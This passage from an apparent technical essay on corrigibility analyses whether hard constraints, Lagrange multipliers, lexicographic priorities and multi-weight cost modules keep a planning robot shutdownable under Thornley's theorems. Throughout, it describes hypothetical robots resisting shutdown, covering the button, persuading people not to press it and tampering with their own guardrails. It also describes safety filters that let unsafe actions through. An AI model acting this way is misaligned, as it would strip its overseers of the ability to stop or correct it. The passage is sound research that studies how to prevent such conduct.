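The designer could give every forbidden plan an infinite cost. The two plans then tie, and they still tie if the robot packs an extra box after cutting the wire. The planner is indifferent between the plans, and this is not a gap, because it gives the plan the same infinite cost with or without the extra box and so doesn't count the box as an improvement. The only change it counts as an improvement is one that makes a plan permitted, and that breaks the tie.

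A second option is to delete forbidden plans without scoring them and to return nothing if no plan is left. This does leave a gap in the ranking. For example, the ranking includes a permitted plan that leaves two boxes unpacked but not the wire-cutting plan, so neither is above the other. If the permitted plan is improved to pack one more box, the planner ranks the new version above the old one but still ranks neither against the wire-cutting plan. Because the gap remains after this improvement, Completeness fails.

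However, the gap is hard to find in the robot's behaviour. The robot always takes a permitted plan over a forbidden one, which is a preference by Thornley's definition. If every plan on offer is forbidden, it picks none of them, whereas an agent with a gap would pick one at random.

The third option is to rank forbidden plans by the size of the violation, for example by the probability that the button stops working. The planner can then choose the least bad plan when every plan is forbidden. Permitted plans come first, in order of task cost, and forbidden plans follow, in order of violation. Two forbidden plans with equal violations tie, and the slightest reduction in either violation breaks the tie, so there is no gap. A robot with several guardrails would also need a common scale to compare violations such as a small collision and a covered button, which would bring back the weights that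 constraints were supposed to replace.

### A gap in the wrong place

POST requires gaps between earlier and later shutdowns, but a guardrail only separates plans that break a rule from plans that don't. Among permitted plans, the robot still ranks early shutdowns against late ones, and it usually prefers the late ones because they give it time to pack more boxes. Given two permitted runs, one ending after step 1 with two boxes unpacked and the other ending after step 2 with none unpacked, it would always choose the longer one.

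Redrawing the boundary wouldn't help, because deleting plans can't create a preference gap between plans the planner may still choose. To leave early and late shutdowns unranked, the designer would have to delete every plan of one length, and the planner would then never choose that length.

So if a hard constraint makes the robot allow shutdown, it works as a prohibition and avoids Thornley's First Theorem in the same way as the button charge.

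### Independence and Continuity

Constraints change which axioms the planner obeys. Suppose the limit on the risk of a violation is 1%, and the planner has these options.

| Option | Risk of violation | Task cost | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 0 | No |
| Y | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Z | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Even mix of X and Z | 1% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Even mix of Y and Z | 0 | 5 | Yes |

Y beats X because X is over the limit. But mixing X with Z halves its risk and brings it within the limit, so the mix of X and Z beats the mix of Y and Z. This reversal violates independence, which requires that mixing both options with Z leave their order unchanged.

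This matters for a planner that keeps replanning. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot chooses between X and Y or has to do Z. Before the toss, the plan "X if heads, Z if tails" has a total risk of 1%, so the planner adopts it. If the coin lands heads, X now has a risk of 2%, so the planner switches to Y. A planner that could predict this switch would have a reason to tamper with the constraint. It would accept up to 2.5 units of extra cost to stop its later self from applying the guardrail again, because that is the difference in cost between the plan it adopted and the one it would otherwise end up following.

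A risk limit of zero breaks Continuity. Let X cost 0 and Y cost 5, both without risk, and let W be sure to violate the constraint. The planner prefers X to Y and Y to W, so Continuity requires some mix of X and W to be better than Y. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of W is over the limit, so every mix is worse than Y. A limit of 1% also breaks Continuity if X has a risk of exactly 1% and W a risk of 2%, because every mix of the two is again over the limit and therefore worse than Y.

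*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both failures in agents that maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) contrasts these agents with agents that rank their costs in strict order of priority, which break only Continuity. It also notes that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random.

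The choice between X and Y in the table shows why. A planner that may randomise does best by taking each half the time, which has a risk of 1% and a cost of 2.5. Lowering Y's cost slightly, to 4.9, doesn't change the proportion, because the risk limit sets it. This is the ice cream pattern again, but the planner would take X every time if the limit allowed, and it would accept up to 2.5 units of extra cost to bring X's risk down to 1%. A neutral agent wouldn't accept extra cost to shift probability between options it doesn't rank.

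The same reasoning applies to Allow and Resist. If the designer sets a 1% limit on the chance of touching the button, a planner that can randomise will resist in one run out of a hundred, which lowers its expected cost from 1.8 to 1.794. The designer probably meant the 1% to allow for accidents, but the planner deliberately uses all of it. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe area. If the limit is above zero, the lowest-cost path can cut through part of the area, whereas a limit of zero makes the robot go round it.

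### A constraint as a changing price

Engineers often enforce a constraint by converting it into a cost. They add the excess risk to the task cost, multiplied by a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier:

C(x) + λ(R(x) − δ)

The multiplier λ is the most task cost the planner will accept to reduce risk by one unit. The planner starts with some value of λ and finds the plan that minimises C(x) + λ(R(x) − δ). If that plan's risk is above δ, the planner raises λ and plans again. If the risk is below δ, it lowers λ, though never below zero. Since λδ is the same for every plan within a round, each round compares plans by C(x) + λR(x), which is an ordinary weighted sum.

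The weight λ now depends on the situation. For a rule against touching the button, R is 1 for Resist and 0 for Allow, so λ has to exceed whatever the robot expects to gain by resisting. This threshold equals the minimum button charge, which ranges from 0.6 for two boxes in the second step to 79 for a hundred. But a designer has to guess a fixed charge in advance, while λ rises with the expected gain from resisting.

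That advantage disappears if the designer freezes λ after training, because the button then adds a fixed penalty to the robot's total cost, which a large enough job will outweigh.

The conversion can also fail outright, as it does if X and Y are joined by a compromise plan, V, with a risk of 1% and a cost of 4. Under a 1% limit, a planner that must pick a single plan picks V. With a multiplier, V beats X only if λ is above 400 and beats Y only if λ is below 100, so no value of λ makes the planner pick V. Bowling and colleagues cite a more general result by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, that constrained problems usually can't be turned into problems of maximising a single reward. A hard constraint therefore can't always be replaced by a weighted sum, however well the weight is chosen, but it still leaves no gap where POST needs one.

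### Forbidding Resist

With a limit of zero on touching the button, the packing robot rules out Resist and chooses Allow, which has a cost of 1.8. It would do the same if the second step offered a hundred boxes. In this case a simple rule works as well as Neutrality, and the designer doesn't have to train anything or estimate what the robot might gain.

The rule works only if the world model predicts the contact and the guardrail detects it. Like the button charge, it doesn't affect Persuade, so the robot now talks the person out of pressing the button instead.

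A broader rule could forbid any plan that makes early shutdown less likely than it is under Allow. Resist and Persuade both lower that probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the planner would delete both. But the designer would have to choose a baseline plan for every new situation. The rule would also forbid honest work that led the person to change their mind about stopping the robot.

LeCun also proposes that the machine plan at several levels, with guardrails at each. The higher levels predict further ahead in more abstract terms and set subtasks for the lower ones. A high-level plan to finish an order by seven o'clock might represent the order and the deadline but not the button. A rule about the button could then apply only at a lower level, and by that point the machine may already have a subtask that requires it to stay on.

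### Absolute rules under risk

Moral philosophers have studied a closely related problem. Some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, and it isn't obvious how they should apply to an act that only might be of the forbidden kind. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the question with the example of a skier who is endangering several people's lives. The only way to save them is to kill the skier, but nobody is sure whether the skier is endangering them on purpose.

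*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to every theory on which some reasons outweigh any amount of some lesser good. Such a theory can forbid all acts that might break a rule, only acts that are certain to break it, or acts whose chance of breaking it is above some threshold. A designer who sets δ has the same three options.

A limit of zero on the probability of a violation forbids nearly everything. Huemer points out that any act has some chance of breaking a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make every act wrong. Likewise, a packing robot with a realistic world model will always predict some chance of bumping into the stop button. A rule that forbids only acts certain to cause a violation permits too much, since it would allow even a deliberate attempt to cover the button because the attempt might fail.

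Thresholds avoid both extremes, but two acts can each be permissible, whether or not the other happens, and still be forbidden together. Suppose the limit on the risk of disabling the button is 1%, and each day's plan has a 0.9% risk. Each plan passes by itself, but two together have a risk of about 1.8%, and over 250 working days the risk is about 90%.

The designer could apply the limit to the whole year instead. Huemer objects that such a limit would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even courts that convicted people only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold would exceed the limit after enough trials. For the robot, a yearly limit of 1% leaves about 0.004% a day, which may be too little to work with. If the robot reached the limit early, it would have to stand idle for the rest of the year. A company with ten thousand robots would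 also have to decide whether the limit applied to each robot or to all of them together.

Another reply sets the limit separately for each person at risk. Huemer's counterexample involves choosing which of several cities to bomb, but the same problem arises in a warehouse. With a limit of 1% per person, the rule forbids a plan that has a 1.1% chance of injuring one particular worker. It permits a plan that is certain to injure one of two hundred workers chosen at random, because each worker's risk is only 0.5%.

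A third reply limits the prohibition to what the agent intends. A planner could apply this rule by checking whether a plan would still be worth choosing if interfering with the button had no effect on the button. Resist fails this test because its cost would be 2.8 without the change in the odds, compared with 1.8 for Allow. A plan that only risks brushing against the button passes. But Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy, then defends himself by arguing that the plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier. Thornley's paperclip factory, built on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient, would pass the test in the same way.

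#### Infinite costs and ignored risks

If violations have infinite cost, a planner that minimises expected cost can't distinguish a high risk of violation from a low one. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) describes a doctor who must choose one of three medicines for a patient with a fatal disease. All three cure the disease, but they have a 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million chance of causing a fatal reaction. If a death has infinite disvalue, all three have the same infinite expected disvalue, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest.

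The packing robot would be in the same position. If Allow carries a one-in-a-million chance of brushing the button, Allow and Resist both have infinite expected cost. The planner is then indifferent between them, so the infinite penalty for touching the button doesn't stop it from covering the button. A gradient-based search would also have no gradient to follow, because a small change in the plan wouldn't change its cost.

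Smith argues that decision theory can represent absolute priorities, but not that anything has such priority. His framework combines a strict ordering of values with permission to ignore very small risks. It is hard to decide what counts as one risk. In his example, ten out of ten million painkillers are poisoned, and people may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The probability of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so if each pill is a separate outcome, all ten may be ignored. Their combined probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore.

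Designers could make this mistake with guardrails by replacing a single rule against disabling the button with ten rules, each against one way of disabling it. If each rule allows a risk of up to 1%, the total risk could reach almost 10%.

Smith judges whether a risk is small enough to ignore by how much explanation the outcome would need if it happened, rather than by its probability. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need explaining. Drawing a particular poisoned pill from a pile known to contain it would not, so dividing up the risk doesn't make it ignorable. This is promising for moral theory, but a world model that predicts futures and their probabilities doesn't measure how much explanation an outcome would need, so a designer would have to build that measure.

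Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If certainly breaking a rule has a finite weight W against an act, then a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. A weighted expected cost already works this way, so the designer would again have to choose a button charge. These paradoxes are less damaging for an engineer than for a moral theory, because an engineer can choose a limit by convention and revise it later. But choosing δ still means balancing how much work gets done against the risk of losing the stop button.

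### Guardrails on learned world models

In practice, the planner has to estimate the risk of a violation from a learned representation. Researchers increasingly do this with a safety filter, which checks each action the planner proposes and, if it looks unsafe, replaces it with a backup such as braking.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested filters on a planner that steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. The planner has to use camera images to locate a block that sits in a different place each time. It uses a JEPA world model that LeCun helped to develop. An encoder trained to predict its own next representation may discard information that doesn't help it predict. If it gives a safe state and a dangerous one the same representation, no filter that relies on that representation can distinguish them.

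That happened with the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's representation couldn't distinguish the scenes in any pair. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

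The researchers set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The filter on the planner's representation accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of the unsafe actions that involved the block. A filter can therefore meet an average limit and still have a serious weakness in one category. If interference with the stop button made up 1% of all unsafe actions, a filter could accept every instance and still meet a 2% limit.

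Filters can also leave the planner with almost no permitted actions. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, although many runs ended in collisions. When the filter used the planner's own representation, the planner reached only 39%, and in 61% of runs it got stuck without reaching the goal or hitting anything. Adding safety labels to the world model's training didn't help, since the planner then got stuck in 68% of runs. When the filter used the separate encoder, the planner again reached 72% of goals and got stuck in 22% of runs. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest that a guardrail may need its own perception system.

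Braking is a good backup for a ball in a maze because a ball at rest is safe, but it might be a poor one for a robot holding a heavy box over a conveyor belt.

A filter that learns what is dangerous by simulating the future also inherits the world model's mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. An earlier filter, which checks whether several predictions differ, failed to prevent a crash because the predictions were similar but all wrong. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with later sensor readings. When the error grows, it evaluates the action over a wider range of possible states and uses the worst result.

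This filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative when a real robot arm had to tip a tomato into a bin using delayed camera images. But the filter can react only to errors it has already observed. A robot that has never been shut down has no record of how well it predicts shutdown, and it may learn that it misjudged a plan only after the shutdown button has stopped working.

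Neither filter can protect against a danger that nobody has specified. Most filters learn a fixed set of failures in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user add a failure at run time by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. A user could supply a picture of a covered stop button, but it is hard to see what picture would show that someone had been persuaded not to press it.

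Constrained planning makes errors in the check more dangerous, because the planner searches for low-cost plans that pass. Suppose it samples 300 candidates, as the planner in the maze did, and 100 of them involve resisting shutdown. If the check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each of those, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. If resisting lowers the task cost, the planner will choose that plan over every plan that allows shutdown. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner has selected.

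## Do lexicographic cost orderings leave useful gaps?

If every plan carries some risk, a hard constraint with a limit of zero forbids them all, while a lexicographic ordering always leaves the planner with a choice. The planner picks whichever of two plans has the lower expected safety cost. It compares their task costs only if the expected safety costs are exactly equal, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match.

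Suppose the packing robot's safety cost is 1 if it interferes with the stop button and 0 if it doesn't, while its task cost is still the number of boxes left unpacked. If we write each plan's costs as (safety, task), Allow is (0, 1.8) and Resist is (1, 1.2). The robot allows shutdown because Allow has the lower safety cost, and it would do so even if it could pack a million boxes in the second step. The designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty to set for interfering with the button.

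### Three axioms out of four

Any two plans either have the same pair of costs or differ on at least one, and the first cost on which they differ decides the ranking. The planner can therefore rank any two plans, so its preferences satisfy Completeness. They are also transitive. If X first beats Y on one cost and Y first beats Z on another, X beats Z on whichever of those costs has the higher priority.

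To check Independence, we mix X and Y with the same third option, Z, giving X and Y the same probability p in their mixtures. On each cost, the difference between the mixtures is p times the difference between X and Y. Since p is above 0, the mixtures first differ on the same cost as X and Y do, and in the same direction, so the ranking doesn't change.

Continuity fails, as it does under a risk limit of zero. Take three options:

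A = (0, 0), B = (0, 5), C = (1, 0)

The robot prefers A to B because A leaves fewer boxes unpacked, and B to C because B is safer. But a mixture that gives C with probability ε and A otherwise has expected costs of (ε, 0), so it is worse than B for any ε above 0.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that giving up only Continuity leads to lexicographic preferences. In Shakerinava and colleagues' version, preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if they compare lists of expected utilities in lexicographic order. If Continuity also holds, a list with one entry is enough. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation. So a designer who gives up only Continuity gets a strict order of priorities, with no gaps in the agent's preferences.

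Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy all four axioms, two numbers are enough. The planner first compares the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and breaks ties by the expected utility if it is avoided.

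A designer can add any multiple of the safety cost to the task cost without changing the ranking, because the task cost matters only when the safety costs are equal. But adding some of the task cost to the safety cost can change the ranking. For example, if a learned safety cost wrongly rises by 0.001 for each unpacked box, the robot will resist once the second step offers more than about 1,250 boxes, as it would with a weighted sum.

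Strict priority behaves better than a constraint when the robot replans. In the coin-toss example, where the constrained planner changed its plan after heads, a lexicographic planner rejects the risky option both before and after the toss, so it has no reason to tamper with its own guardrail. Shakerinava and colleagues prove more generally that, in finite problems where later results count for less than earlier ones, a lexicographic planner has one fixed choice in each state that is best wherever it starts. It therefore never needs to choose at random, whereas an agent with a gap does choose at random.

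### Fewer ties than a sum

A planner that minimises the sum of two costs is indifferent between plans with costs (0, 5), (1, 4) and (5, 0). A lexicographic planner ranks them in that order, from best to worst. It treats two plans as equal only when both costs match, and the slightest improvement in either cost then breaks the tie, so every tie is indifference rather than a gap.

The earlier argument that a weighted sum leaves no gaps relied on giving each option a single number. A lexicographic ordering can't be represented that way if both costs vary continuously. Each level of safety would need its own interval of the number line to hold all the task costs at that level, and the line can't contain that many separate intervals. The ranking is still complete, because replacing a single number with a list of costs doesn't create gaps if the planner has a rule that settles every comparison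 between lists.

### Why the shutdown theorems still apply

Thornley's First Theorem does not include Continuity among its six conditions. Thorstad describes one of the six, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, as a weakened form of Independence, and a lexicographic planner satisfies Independence in full. The planner also satisfies Better Chances, because moving probability from Y to X changes each expected cost in proportion to the difference in that cost between X and Y.

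A strict order of priorities therefore gives no protection unless the top priority concerns the button. Suppose the robot's safety cost counts broken conveyor belts, and neither plan puts the belt at risk. Allow is then (0, 1.8) and Resist is (0, 1.2), so the robot resists.

Giving safety strict priority can turn a tiny difference in risk into an overriding preference about shutdown. Suppose each step the robot runs adds a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the belt. The robot expects to run for 1.1 steps under Allow and 1.9 under Resist, so it allows shutdown to protect the belt. But it would also give up any number of boxes to provoke an earlier shutdown. If running instead made the belt slightly safer, the robot would give up any number of boxes to stay on.

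Like a button charge, putting the button first avoids the First Theorem by violating Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It also violates the matching condition of the Third Theorem, because the robot is no longer indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button.

However, the Second Theorem applies in full. Among trajectories in which the robot leaves the button alone, it still ranks early shutdowns against late ones and usually prefers the late ones. Persuade, the plan to talk the person out of pressing the button, has costs of (0, 1.2), so the robot chooses it over Allow.

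Thornley worries that an aversion to manipulation may be too weak or too narrow. A written order of priorities resolves only the first worry.

### Putting the shutdown order first

Benavoli and colleagues give the top priority to doing what the person has asked, rather than to leaving a button alone. In their model, the person first states whether they want the robot off. The robot then chooses a pair, consisting of whether it shuts down and what it does about the task. They set three requirements:

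- If the person wants the robot off, it never blocks the shutdown.
- If the person wants it on, it never causes a shutdown.
- Its ranking of task results doesn't depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of on and off doesn't depend on the task.

By a standard result in utility theory, the third requirement means that the utility is a shutdown term plus a task term. Their Proposition 6 proves that the shutdown term must depend on the person's instruction. Suppose it didn't, and let s be the value of being off, r the value of running, and d the largest difference the task can make. Obeying every order to stop requires s > r + d. Never stopping unasked requires r > s + d. Since d can't be negative, they can't both be true.

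The obedience bonus γ described earlier depends on the instruction in this way, because the robot earns it for stopping or for carrying on, whichever the person asked. γ has to be greater than d, so a robot with k jobs of up to three boxes each needs a γ above 3k, and no fixed bonus is large enough for every k.

Making γ infinite removes that limit but gives every obedient plan an infinite total. In ordinary arithmetic with infinity, these totals are equal, so the robot is indifferent between the plans and doesn't count extra boxes as an improvement. This indifference is not a gap, although Benavoli and colleagues call such plans incomparable.

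Proposition 7 replaces the bonus with a list of two entries. The first is 1 if the robot does what the person asked and 0 otherwise, and the second is the task value. This list gives the same ranking as a large enough finite bonus, and it works for any number of jobs.

The match between the list and the bonus depends on the robot being certain whether it will comply. Suppose γ is 4. Under one plan, the robot is sure to comply and packs one box, while under another it has a 99% chance of complying and packs two boxes.

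| Plan | Value with a bonus of 4 | Value as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to comply, one box | 5 | (1, 1) |
| 99% likely to comply, two boxes | 5.96 | (0.99, 2) |

The robot chooses the second plan with the bonus and the first with the list. The model leaves this case out because its robot only decides whether to comply.

Benavoli and colleagues also warn against learning the shutdown term from people's choices. If the training data don't record whether people wanted the robot off, the learned term will favour whichever choice was more common. A robot trained mostly on cases where people wanted a shutdown would obey orders to stop, but it would also stop when no one had asked it to. They suggest writing the shutdown term by hand and learning only the task term. The intrinsic cost in LeCun's architecture already has room for such a handwritten term.

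A more serious problem is that the instruction comes before the robot acts, so nothing it does in the model can change what the person wants. The packing robot has no such limit. If Persuade works, the person now wants the robot on, and by carrying on it does what they asked. If Persuade fails, the robot stops and again does what they asked. The first entry is 1 in both cases, as it is under Allow, so the number of boxes decides and the robot chooses Persuade. (The incomplete preferences in the paper's title belong to people who can't rank some tasks, not to the robot's choice about shutdown.)

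### Five priorities in one sum

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a longer list of priorities. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or turn the assistant off. Its utility has five parts, which Nayebi calls heads:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
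2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the assistant could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task: the ordinary value of the work, which must lie between −B and B.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the formula is a weighted sum:

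U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

Each weight is larger than the next, and three further conditions keep some of them far enough apart. Suppose B is 3 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 1. Weights of 15, 9, 8, 7 and 1 then meet every condition. If B rises to 100, the first weight has to be above 400. The weights depend on the size of the task, much as a button charge does.

Because the assistant maximises the expected value of this sum, its preferences obey all four axioms, including Continuity. With the weights above, acting without approval instead of waiting lowers the sum by 30. A 1% risk of doing so lowers the expected sum by 0.3, so the assistant would accept that risk for one more box. A truly lexicographic agent would refuse it for any number of boxes. Such cases don't arise in Nayebi's theorem because the assistant controls whether it waits. Any gain from acting without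 approval comes with the penalty, which is always larger.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all the criteria for corrigibility across a certain class of environments. The proof assumes that shutdown earns nothing, that the agent can tamper with its own reward, and that some catastrophes score well. The five-part utility is also a single number, so dividing it into parts can't explain how it avoids this result. It avoids the result because its new parts reward the assistant for waiting and for keeping the switch working, which is consistent with ordinary expected utility.

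#### What Nayebi's theorems guarantee

In a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has the lowest possible impact. It pursues the task only once these conditions are met. In the version with many rounds, any agent that the assistant creates inherits the same five heads. This covers the case where a robot leaves the button alone but starts a second robot to finish the work, which a penalty for tampering with the button misses.

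The truthfulness head also rules out some forms of Persuade. The packing robot could claim that a sudden stop would jam the belt only if that were true. Among true messages with equally low impact, the assistant picks the one that is best for the task, given how the person is likely to respond. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact head to deal with that.

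The guarantee weakens when the heads are learned. In a single round, the chance of a failure is at most

(e + 4m) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Here e is how far the planner falls short of the best policy, m is the largest error in the learned utility, and each Δ is a safety margin set by the weights. The weights 15, 9, 8, 7 and 1 give margins of 1, 3 and 1. With a perfect planner (e = 0) and an error of at most a hundredth of a box (m ≤ 0.01), the chance of failure could be as high as 9.3%. Raising the weights widens the margins but also magnifies any error in the heads they multiply.

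The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible history, which is much harder than limiting the average. The maze filter, for example, met its average limit and still failed badly on one kind of danger.

Over many rounds, the margins must also exceed anything the assistant could gain later, which is possible only if it is very impatient. Let g be the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later as a fraction of its value now. The later rounds can change the total by up to 2g/(1 − g) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. The low-impact margin can't be larger than α₄, and the conditions make the first four weights add up to more than 4.5 times α₄, so g has to be below 0.1. Nayebi gives a higher limit, saying that suitable weights exist if g is below about a third at best.

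At that level of impatience, the packing robot would allow shutdown in the original two-box case even without safety terms. The bound on failures over the whole run also becomes too loose to be useful. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the errors by more than a billion, because the last round adds so little to the total that a planner can fail there and still come close to the best total. For more patient agents, Nayebi clips rewards to limit how much the later rounds can matter, and lists automatic adjustment of the weights as future work.

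### When the task cost never matters

A true lexicographic ordering has the opposite weakness to a finite sum, because even the slightest difference in safety decides the choice. This matters little if most plans have exactly the same safety cost. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid where leaving certain squares carries a 10% risk. Two routes from one square are equally safe, so the agent takes the one with the higher reward.

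A learned world model will seldom predict exact ties. Suppose the packing robot predicts these chances of bumping into the stop button by accident.

| Plan | Chance of touching the button | Boxes left unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pack normally | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Pack slowly, away from the button | 0.0009 | 2 |
| Stand still | 0.0001 | 3 |

A robot that ranks plans by their chance of touching the button, and uses task cost only to break ties, stands still. If it samples 300 plans and predicts a slightly different chance for each, there are no ties, so it picks the plan with the lowest chance and task cost has no effect. When the real differences between plans are smaller than the world model's errors, those errors determine which plan it picks.

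The robot may also do more than stand still. It might build a fence around the button to avoid brushing against it, no matter how many boxes it had to give up, and the fence would keep people away from the button too. Or it might provoke its own shutdown, since a robot that is off can't bump into anything. The designer would have to count both as interference.

Benavoli and colleagues raise this problem with an example about driving. If "do not kill" takes strict priority, a robot may refuse to take the car to fetch coffee, because any drive has some chance of killing someone. They reply that an order to shut down is easier to handle, because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for what follows. For example, an aircraft has a qualified pilot on board if the autopilot switches off, and where no such person is available, engineers can design a system to enter a safe state. They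 think strict priority could also work for vaguer rules if similar arrangements were in place, though this would be much harder.

This is a good answer to the worry that stopping might be dangerous, but it doesn't deal with the chance that the robot will fail to stop. A planner that predicts results will assign some plans a slightly higher chance of a loose wire or a missed signal, and those differences will again override the task.

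A designer could avoid this by scoring the robot's decision instead of the predicted result. A plan's safety cost would be 0 unless it included an action that some rule classes as interference. Most plans would then tie on safety cost, and the robot would get on with packing. But the rule would not cover accidents, such as the paperclip factory built on top of the shutdown button.

Benavoli and colleagues would place both "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top of the hierarchy. When the two conflict, a strict ordering has to put one first. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot will refuse to stop if it predicts that stopping would raise the risk of a death by even one in a billion. If the shutdown order comes first, the robot will stop even where that is dangerous, and people will depend on the backup arrangements.

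### Ignoring small differences

The natural fix is to add a tolerance, so that the planner ignores small differences in safety and compares task costs instead. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues that allows each objective some slack of this kind.

Suppose the tolerance is 1, and the robot can work at three speeds: Slow (0, 3), Medium (0.8, 2) and Fast (1.6, 1).

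| Choice | Difference in safety cost | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or Medium | 0.8, which it ignores | Medium, for the lower task cost |
| Medium or Fast | 0.8, which it ignores | Fast, for the lower task cost |
| Slow or Fast | 1.6 | Slow, for the lower safety cost |

These preferences form a cycle, so Transitivity fails. Even if each change of speed adds 0.1 to the task cost, the robot will switch from Slow to Medium, then to Fast, then back to Slow, adding 0.3 in total. The cycle contains no gap, since the robot prefers one speed to the other in every pair. Thornley considers whether breaking Transitivity could keep an agent shutdownable and finds it hard to see how.

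The designer could instead measure the tolerance from the safest plan available. When all three speeds are available, Slow is the safest, Fast falls outside the tolerance and the robot picks Medium. If Slow becomes unavailable, Medium is the safest, Fast falls within the tolerance and the robot picks Fast, which is more dangerous than Medium. Its choice between Medium and Fast depends on whether Slow is available, which breaks Option Set Independence.

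Rounding every expected safety cost down to a whole number avoids both the cycle and the shifting standard. The planner's ranking is then complete and transitive, but it breaks Independence. Let X be (0.9, 0), Y be (0, 1) and Z be (1.2, 0). The safety costs of X and Y both round to 0, so the planner prefers X for its lower task cost. An even mix of X and Z has a safety cost of 1.05, which rounds to 1, while an even mix of Y and Z has a safety cost of 0.6, which rounds to 0. The planner therefore prefers the mix with Y.

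One kind of tolerance does create a gap. Suppose the robot looks only at the number of unpacked boxes and picks at random whenever two plans differ by no more than 1. It picks at random between a cost of 0.8 and a cost of 1.6, and still does so if the second plan's cost falls to 0.4. Yet it always takes 0.4 over 1.6, so its choices follow the ice cream pattern.

The gap is too narrow to help with shutdown. Allow and Resist differ by 0.6, so the robot would resist half the time. If the second step offered twenty boxes, the difference would be 15 and the robot would resist every time. POST requires a gap between early and late shutdowns that remains however many extra boxes are on offer.

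## Could a cost module be built with real gaps?

A cost module that chooses at random within a tolerance of one box has a gap in its preferences, but any larger job closes it. The gaps can be much wider if the module keeps several sets of weights and ranks one plan above another only when the first has a lower cost under every set.

### Several weightings at once

As before, plan A unpacks two boxes using three units of energy, and plan B unpacks one box using six. A designer who doesn't know how much energy should count could give the planner two energy weights, 0.2 and 0.5.

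| Plan | Cost at weight 0.2 | Cost at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| A, trimmed to 2.9 units of energy | 2.58 | 3.45 |
| B | 2.2 | 4 |

A has a lower cost than B under one weight and a higher cost under the other, so the planner ranks neither above the other. The trimmed A is also unranked against B, even though it has a lower cost than the original A under both weights. This is the ice cream pattern. The gap is real because both weights apply to every choice, whereas the configurator that switched between them had a complete ranking at any one moment. The gap would close if A used less than one unit of energy, because A would then have a lower cost than B under both weights.

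Adding every weight between 0.2 and 0.5 makes no difference. Each plan's cost changes linearly with the weight, so a plan that has a lower cost than another at both 0.2 and 0.5 also has a lower cost at every weight in between.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw in 1944 that a theory without Completeness was possible and would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed one. He looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference the agent has. Such a function can't show where the gaps are, because it also ranks options that the agent doesn't. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. The agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at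 least as much expected utility. They prove that such a set exists whenever the ranking satisfies Transitivity, Independence and a form of Continuity, provided the set of possible outcomes is compact, as every finite set is.

The packing robot keeps Transitivity and Independence because each weighting obeys them separately. Continuity depends on how the planner treats partial ties. Suppose it prefers X to Y only when every weighting makes X strictly cheaper. With a finite number of weightings, Continuity then holds as defined earlier, because a mixture that passes the highest threshold satisfies them all. Dubra and colleagues also let the agent prefer X when some weightings favour it and the rest tie. Their form of Continuity requires only that rankings survive when lotteries approach a limit, and the earlier form can fail. For example, compare three plans under weights of 0.2 and 0.5:

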